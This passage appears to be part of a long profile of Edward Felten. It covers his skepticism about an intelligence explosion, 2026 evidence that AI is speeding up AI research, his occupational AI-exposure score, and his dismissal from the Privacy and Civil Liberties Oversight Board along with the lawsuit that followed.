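The next day CITP published the second post, in which Felten considered very fast exponential growth instead. His best historical comparison was Moore's Law. He wrote that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing had been "a big deal" but had not fundamentally changed human existence. He argued that people don't value computing power for its own sake, and that using it to get things they do value, such as better health, brings sharply diminishing returns.

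Felten used chess as a measurable example. Players' strength is expressed as an Elo rating, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 percent of the points in their games. The ratings of the best programs had risen nearly linearly for more than 30 years, while both computers and algorithms had improved exponentially.

What if designing better machines is like chess? An exponential increase in the designer's intelligence would then bring only a linear increase in how well it designs. In Felten's version, growth is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence:

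dM/dt = k log M, so M grows roughly like t log t

This growth is barely faster than linear. The machine improves itself forever without an explosion, so Good was wrong to write "unquestionably". Felten found it "very plausible" that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to have proved it. He based this view on his knowledge of computational complexity theory, the study of how much more one can achieve with more computing resources, and put the burden of proof on those who predicted an explosion. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) similarly argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions its defenders have not adequately supported.

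Felten's logic is sound, but chess is weak evidence for the premise. The three equations differ only in how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth, and chess programs do not design their successors. Their ratings reflect what people achieved with better hardware and ideas, in a game with a best possible result, so the ratings cannot show how strong the feedback would be in AI research.

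### The choice of yardstick

Readers also criticized the measurement. Felten conceded part of their point in CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), where he defined a rival scale, ExpElo, by exponentiating the Elo rating. Both scales give the same predictions about who will win, using the difference between two ratings in Elo and their ratio in ExpElo. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year, which is linear growth in Elo. Under the standard Elo formula, the same record is exponential growth in ExpElo, doubling about every 2.4 years. Anyone can rescale any measure this way, so a graph cannot show whether progress is "really" exponential.

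Felten thought Elo was still the natural choice. Chess officials had adopted it long before the debate, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 Elo points wide. Sami Liedes, a reader, replied that chess results only rank players, so every numerical scale is arbitrary and its growth rate isn't evidence of anything. Felten called this "arguably correct for chess" but said that many AI tasks do have a natural measure, such as the share of images a system labels wrongly. His answer was fair, but conceding the point about chess weakened his main evidence, the chess graph.

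He also argued that perfect play sets a limit on ratings, a point that did not depend on the scale. A program that makes a mistake in 1 percent of positions, in games lasting fifty moves, would err about once every two games. Against a perfect opponent it would draw the games it played without errors and so collect at least a quarter of the points, which puts it no more than 200 Elo points below perfection. Research by Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would rate around 3600. The program Stockfish was then at about 3400, and Felten put AlphaZero, the new program from Google's DeepMind, at perhaps 3500. He expected the line to flatten within a few years.

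CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* extended the idea of a limit to tasks scored by error rate. Felten assumed that a right answer is worth R, a wrong one is worth less, and people use either a human or a machine, whichever makes fewer mistakes. The machine adds no value until its error rate matches that of people. The value then rises quickly and levels off at R, so a graph covering a long period looks like a single step. For instance, if people err 4 percent of the time and the machine's error rate halves every year once it matches theirs, three-quarters of the possible gain arrives within two years.

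One reader asked whether a step in performance was not "a kind of singularity", since machines that went from useless to nearly perfect at most human work within a few years would change life forever, even without infinite growth. Felten's model covers one task at a time, and he acknowledged that a better solution to one task might improve others. Leaving out that effect matters most for AI research, where the task is making better AI.

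Michael Morehouse had made a related point in a comment on the third post. He argued that once one machine plays chess almost perfectly, people can copy it without limit, so progress could continue by "growing out" into more machines after the machine itself stopped improving. Felten replied that nobody was making endless chess machines, because they would do little for human life. His answer works for chess but not for a machine that can do research, which companies would have every reason to copy.

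Felten had promised to discuss in later posts how different AI tasks are connected and why, if the theory were right, the singularity had not already happened. Those posts would have dealt with the strongest objections, but CITP lists only four posts in the series.

### The November 2026 evidence

Felten's published views on AI come from posts he wrote almost five years before ChatGPT, when AlphaZero was the newest program under discussion. His central question was how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. In November 2026, there was evidence on this question from inside a leading developer.

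METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

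The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Lorica reported estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and 1.4 times with other companies' models included. Outsiders also cannot check all the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

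Felten was right to expect diminishing returns. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much faster research must go to double overall progress. A model's capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, which brings the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

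So a tenfold gain in research labor buys perhaps a doubling of progress. Those are steep diminishing returns, and yet progress accelerated.

This is evidence against the logarithmic equation, the most important part of Felten's case. Under that equation, the pace of growth doubles only when intelligence is squared. A machine at 1,000 on some scale would have to reach a million, which would take more than 400 times as long as it took to reach 1,000. The exact figure depends on the scale, but growth barely faster than linear should not double its pace within about a year after decades of research. Felten's guess that machine design would behave like chess now looks much less plausible than it did in 2018.

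METR measured the acceleration with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Switching from a scale like Elo to one like ExpElo would not remove the acceleration, because a line that becomes twice as steep on the first scale becomes exponential growth with half the doubling time on the second. The choice of models matters more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. That would resemble Felten's single step, but the unreleased models do not fit this reading.

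Other evidence uses perplexity, which reflects how badly a model predicts text it has not seen and is closer to the error rates Felten preferred. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of perplexity and argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

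These figures show a faster pace but not its cause, and they leave out part of what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) added Anthropic's own curve and noted that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. Felten had called the numerical measurement of intelligence "fraught with complexity". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

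Some of Felten's claims are unaffected. A doubled pace is still finite, so this evidence does not support a literal singularity, and one acceleration does not establish that doublings will keep getting shorter. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Felten's observation that huge gains in computing changed human life only gradually also stands, since much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and is of little use in predicting how fast medicine or government will improve.

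Felten wanted believers to explain how machine design could sustain the necessary feedback loop. But METR has now estimated that such a loop is at work, and according to Mowshowitz, it observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. The burden of proof has therefore moved to skeptics, who as of late 2026 need to explain what will stop the loop.

### Which jobs AI affects

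Felten, Manav Raj of the University of Pennsylvania and Robert Seamans of New York University developed the AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE) score in papers from 2018 and 2021. The score estimates how much an occupation relies on abilities related to advances in AI. They explained the method and adapted it to language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023).

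The score links ten applications of AI, including image recognition, translation and strategy games, to 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. The list of applications came from EFF, which tracks AI progress and had also supplied Felten's chess graph. The abilities came from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes more than 800 occupations. Survey respondents rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding an ability's ten ratings gives its exposure, A. An occupation's score is then the average exposure of its abilities, weighted by how prevalent (L) and how important (I) each one is in that occupation:

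AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I), summed over the 52 abilities

In an invented case with only two abilities, written comprehension has an exposure of 6 and arm-hand steadiness has an exposure of 1. A proofreader scores 5 for both the prevalence and the importance of comprehension, and 1 for both on steadiness. Multiplying prevalence by importance gives weights of 25 and 1, so the proofreader's exposure score is (6 × 25 + 1 × 1) / 26, or about 5.8. A dental technician with weights of 4 for comprehension and 20 for steadiness has a lower exposure score of (6 × 4 + 1 × 20) / 24, or about 1.8.

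The original ranking counted all ten applications equally and put genetic counselors first, followed by financial examiners and actuaries. For the 2023 version, Felten and his co-authors counted only language modeling. Telemarketers moved to the top, and university and college teachers took 14 of the next 19 places, led by teachers of English, foreign languages and history. Legal services became the most exposed industry, ahead of securities and investments and two branches of insurance.

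Exposure to AI also rose with pay across the 708 occupations that Felten and colleagues could match to wage data. The White House economic report of December 2016 had forecast that the lowest-paid workers would be most likely to lose their jobs. The two findings are compatible because exposure scores do not predict job losses. Felten and his colleagues chose the word "exposure" so as not to prejudge whether AI replaces workers or assists them. For example, software could listen to a telemarketer's call and give the telemarketer useful prompts, or it could make the call itself, and the occupation's score would be the same in both cases.

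A deeper weakness is that abilities are very general. Telemarketers and history professors rank close together at the top because both depend on understanding and producing language, but their daily tasks are quite different, and an employer deciding what to automate looks at tasks. In the 2023 results, removing nine of the ten applications barely changed the scores, with a correlation of 0.979 between the old and new versions. This is probably because the score mainly separates desk jobs from manual ones and is less able to distinguish among desk jobs, though language may account for most of what AI can offer at work. The score works well for comparing broad groups of occupations but poorly for predicting what will happen to a particular job.

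### Princeton and Offchain Labs

While Felten directed CITP, the center released four case studies as part of the Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics, a project on what AI's effects on society mean for philosophical ideals and institutions. When Felten introduced a Princeton lecture on AI and jobs by Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, he said that the technology industry was at a crossroads.

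Felten retired from Princeton in July 2021, while serving on the PCLOB. He co-founded Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, a system that makes Ethereum transactions faster and cheaper by processing them outside the main blockchain. This work is closer to his early research on computer systems than to AI policy.

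## Surveillance oversight and the dismissal from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, 2013–2026

### What phone records reveal

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call but not its content, and officials defended the program partly on that ground. The American Civil Liberties Union sued over the program in *ACLU v. Clapper*. Felten, who had returned to Princeton from the FTC, wrote an expert declaration for the case in August and testified on the same subject to the Senate Judiciary Committee on October 2.

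Felten argued that such records, called metadata, can reveal as much as the calls themselves. He imagined a young woman who calls her gynecologist, then her mother, then a man she has often spoken to after 11 p.m. in recent months, and then a family planning center that offers abortions. Together, the calls suggest a story that none of them would suggest alone. Even one call can be revealing if it is to a hotline with a single purpose, such as helping rape victims or people considering suicide.

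Metadata is also easier for computers to handle. Speech comes in many languages and is full of slang, while every call record has the same few fields, so a program can sort billions of them. Felten estimated that 3 billion calls a day, at 50 bytes a record, would produce about 50 terabytes a year, which would have fit on a couple of dozen ordinary hard drives. Callers can encrypt what they say, but they cannot easily hide metadata, because the phone company has to know whom they are calling.

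Analysts could search the NSA's database only if they started from a phone number they reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, but they could then follow its contacts outward for three steps. If every phone has 75 contacts, three steps take in 75³, or about 420,000, phones. Inferences from these records can also be wrong. The woman in Felten's example might have been making the calls for a friend.

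### A board that can examine but not command

The PCLOB investigated the same program, and in January 2014, more than four years before Felten joined, a majority of its members concluded that the program lacked an adequate legal basis and recommended ending it. They also examined the successes that intelligence officials had credited to the program and found those claims unsupported. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, a federal appeals court agreed with the board's reading of the law, and Congress adopted most of the board's recommendations in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

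The board had not always been so free to criticize the government. Judge Reggie Walton traced its history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 proposed a board to protect civil liberties, and in 2004 Congress created one inside the Executive Office of the President. Its members served "at the pleasure of the President". In 2007 one of them, Lanny Davis, resigned after the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first annual report. That August, Congress made the board an independent agency, gave its five members six-year terms, required the Senate to confirm all of them, and allowed no more than three to come from one party.

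The board may see classified records and must report to Congress and the president at least twice a year. Its reports must include minority views and any recommendations that the executive branch has not adopted, and it must publish as much as secrecy rules allow. Members testify when Congress asks. But the board cannot stop a program or punish an agency, so its influence depends on persuading people who can. It also cannot issue a subpoena. If someone outside the government refuses to cooperate, the board can ask the attorney general for a subpoena, and the attorney general may refuse but must explain why in writing.

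Trump nominated Felten in March 2018, and the Senate confirmed him that October for a term with about three months left. Trump nominated him again in March 2019, and the Senate confirmed him in June for a full second term, due to end on January 29, 2025.

### Phone records again, and Section 702

The 2015 law left the records with the phone companies but let the NSA obtain those within two steps of a suspect. The agency still received about 534 million records in 2017, counting duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. It found that companies had sent records it had no right to receive, deleted all the records it had collected under the program since 2015, and suspended the program in early 2019. The board, whose five members included Felten, reported in February 2020 that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and yielded 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these contained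 information the FBI did not already have, and one of the two led the FBI to open an investigation. The program's legal authority lapsed in March 2020.

The board split over a more valuable program, which operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Section 702 lets the government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. There were about 246,000 targets in 2022. The government also collects Americans' communications with those targets, and officials can later search the stored messages for a particular American.

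In September 2023 the board's three Democrats (Felten, Travis LeBlanc and the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin) recommended that Congress require the special court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance to review each search for an American's communications. Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno dissented in the 3–2 vote. Both sides wanted Congress to renew the law, but they disagreed about whether a judge should have to review searches of communications already collected.

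The dissenters argued that the government had already collected the messages lawfully, and that waiting for a court would in practice prevent searches that protect Americans, such as those that identify the victims of a foreign cyberattack. They could also point to reforms at the FBI, whose searches for Americans had fallen from nearly 3 million in one year to about 119,000 in the next. The majority answered that an agency's internal rules are a weaker safeguard than a judge. The fall in searches supports both sides to some extent, because it showed that the FBI could restrain itself but also that it had been running many searches it turned out not to need. In April 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement in a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years without one.

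### Dismissal by email

On January 21, 2025, the day after Trump's second inauguration, Trent Morse, the deputy director of presidential personnel, emailed each of the three Democrats, asking them to resign by the close of business on January 23 or lose their positions. He gave no reason. Felten and LeBlanc did not resign and kept working until January 27, when the agency locked them out of their email accounts. Later that day, Morse wrote to their private email addresses that their positions had ended on January 23 at 17:01. Both asked for the official document dismissing them. Morse told LeBlanc, "This email serves as the Presidential action," and did not answer Felten.

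Franklin lost her position too, though her time on the board would have ended on January 29 anyway. Williams, a Republican, was the only member left, and the board needs three for a quorum, so it could no longer begin new investigations or issue reports as a board. The government pointed out that staff could continue projects the full board had opened, and that Williams could publish her own reports. Some work continued, but a report by one member carries less authority than one from a bipartisan board, and it includes no dissent for readers to compare with its conclusions.

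Felten and LeBlanc had been working on the board's semiannual report, a study of facial recognition in airport security, and a new report on Section 702, which was due to expire in April 2026. They told the court that without them the Section 702 report was very unlikely to be ready before Congress had to vote. The government replied that an update to the 2023 report would take much less time.

LeBlanc and Felten sued on February 24. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, they alleged that the dismissals would "deny the Board a quorum" and deprive Congress of information it needed to oversee the executive branch. They asked the court to reinstate them and, at first, to award up to $10,000 in back pay, but dropped the back pay claim in March.

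### Did Congress protect the board's members?

A president can normally dismiss the officials he appoints, unless they have for-cause removal protection, which allows dismissal only for reasons such as neglect of duty or misconduct. To win, LeBlanc and Felten had to show that Congress had given board members this protection and that the Constitution permitted it.

The law that governs the board does not mention removal. In their *Complaint* (2025), the two argued that the board's whole design implied a limit on the president's power to remove members, because members could not give Congress candid advice if they feared losing their jobs for criticizing the executive branch. They cited the 2007 changes to the law, especially the deletion of the words that had let members serve at the president's pleasure.

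The government answered that Congress knows how to limit removal and does so explicitly when it wants to. It also argued that a protection inferred from the statute's silence would be stronger than a written one, since it would contain no exception for misconduct. LeBlanc and Felten met that objection by accepting that a president could remove members for cause.

On May 21 Walton ruled for LeBlanc and Felten but rejected part of their argument. He agreed with the government that the text of the law gave them no protection against removal. The six-year term did not protect them, because the Supreme Court has long treated a fixed term as a limit on how long an official may serve, not a guarantee. The word "independent" did not protect them either, because it can mean only that an agency is not part of another one.

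Walton relied instead on the board's structure and function. In a 2023 case, *Severino v. Biden*, the federal appeals court in Washington had recognized that Congress could also show through these that it meant to limit removal. The official who lost that case had sat on the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a body of 75 to 101 members, many of them government employees, that advises agencies on their procedures. Walton thought the PCLOB was quite different because it has five paid experts from outside government, limits on party membership and duties to Congress, and its job often requires it to criticize the executive branch. He found these features incompatible with dismissal at will.

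The remaining question was whether the Constitution allowed Congress to protect PCLOB members from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court had allowed such protection for members of the FTC, and later decisions kept an exception for expert boards that do not wield substantial executive power. Walton held that the PCLOB fell within that exception and declared the dismissals void. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2025) allowed LeBlanc to serve until January 29, 2028. Felten's term had already expired, but the law let him stay for up to one more year unless the Senate confirmed a successor sooner.

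The D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2025) suspended Walton's ruling on July 1, less than six weeks after he issued it, while the government appealed. The three judges found the government likely to win, citing a Supreme Court decision from four days earlier that required "very clear and explicit language" to restrict removal. They wrote that courts had occasionally inferred a restriction, but only for bodies that decide cases, such as the commission that once ruled on war damage claims, whereas the PCLOB only analyzes and advises. The Supreme Court had also heard similar arguments about a lost quorum from dismissed members of two other agencies, and had still kept them out while their cases continued.

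The appeals judges had the stronger argument about wording. Congress did want to move the board away from the White House in 2007, but deleting the words that had members serve at the president's pleasure only restored the ordinary rule, which also lets a president dismiss his appointees. The judges' claim that only bodies that decide cases have implied protection is less secure. In 1993 the same court had considered it "likely correct" that a president could remove members of the Federal Election Commission only for cause, although the commission's statute doesn't mention removal and the commission mainly enforces rules.

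The full appeals court declined to rehear the matter on July 18. In August the Justice Department repeated that Congress had created no clear protection from removal, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025). Eleven members of Congress argued in a brief that dismissals without cause would undermine the deliberate reforms of 2007, according to MLex's *President shouldn't be able to remove PCLOB members at will* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reported that on October 1 the court took the case off its calendar to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

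### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to do so in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The vote was 6–3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), and the majority explicitly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected the agency. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote, "If anything more is left of Humphrey's, the Court overrules it," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of turning the president's duty to carry out the laws faithfully into permission to defy them.

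This removed the precedent Walton had relied on for the constitutional half of his ruling. Until then, LeBlanc and Felten mainly had to show that Congress meant in 2007 to protect board members from removal. Now they could lose even if they showed that, because Congress might not have had the power to protect them.

They still have a narrow argument. Roberts reasoned that the president must control the FTC because it "unquestionably exercises executive power", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The FTC makes rules and takes companies to court. The PCLOB does neither, so a court could decide that *Slaughter* does not apply to it. The board's lack of power may help them under the Constitution, but it hurts their case under the statute. The appeals judges refused to read any protection into the statute because, in their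 view, a board that decides no cases did not need it.

Other dismissed officials have fared badly since the decision. The next day the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal by a former member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which rules on federal employees' complaints, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. Law360's *Ex-EEOC Vice Chair Drops Suit Contesting Her Firing* reported that Jocelyn Samuels, formerly of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, dropped her suit because *Slaughter* had left her little legal recourse. Both agencies have powers over individuals or employers that the PCLOB lacks, so neither outcome decides LeBlanc and Felten's case.

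The appeal was still open in mid-November 2026. James (2026) argued in support of the two men on behalf of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. Four days later, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals panel had considered the removal of members of "two obscure government boards". The timing suggests, but does not establish, that the PCLOB was one of them.

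Even a complete victory would not return Felten to the board, because the extra year that Walton's order allowed him ended on January 29, 2026. He is no longer asking for back pay, but he could win a declaration that his dismissal was unlawful, and perhaps legal costs. The government could argue that his part of the case is now moot because no court order would make a practical difference to him. LeBlanc's claim is stronger in this respect because his term has more than a year to run. If LeBlanc returned and Williams were the only other member, the board would still be one member short of a quorum, and only the president can nominate another.
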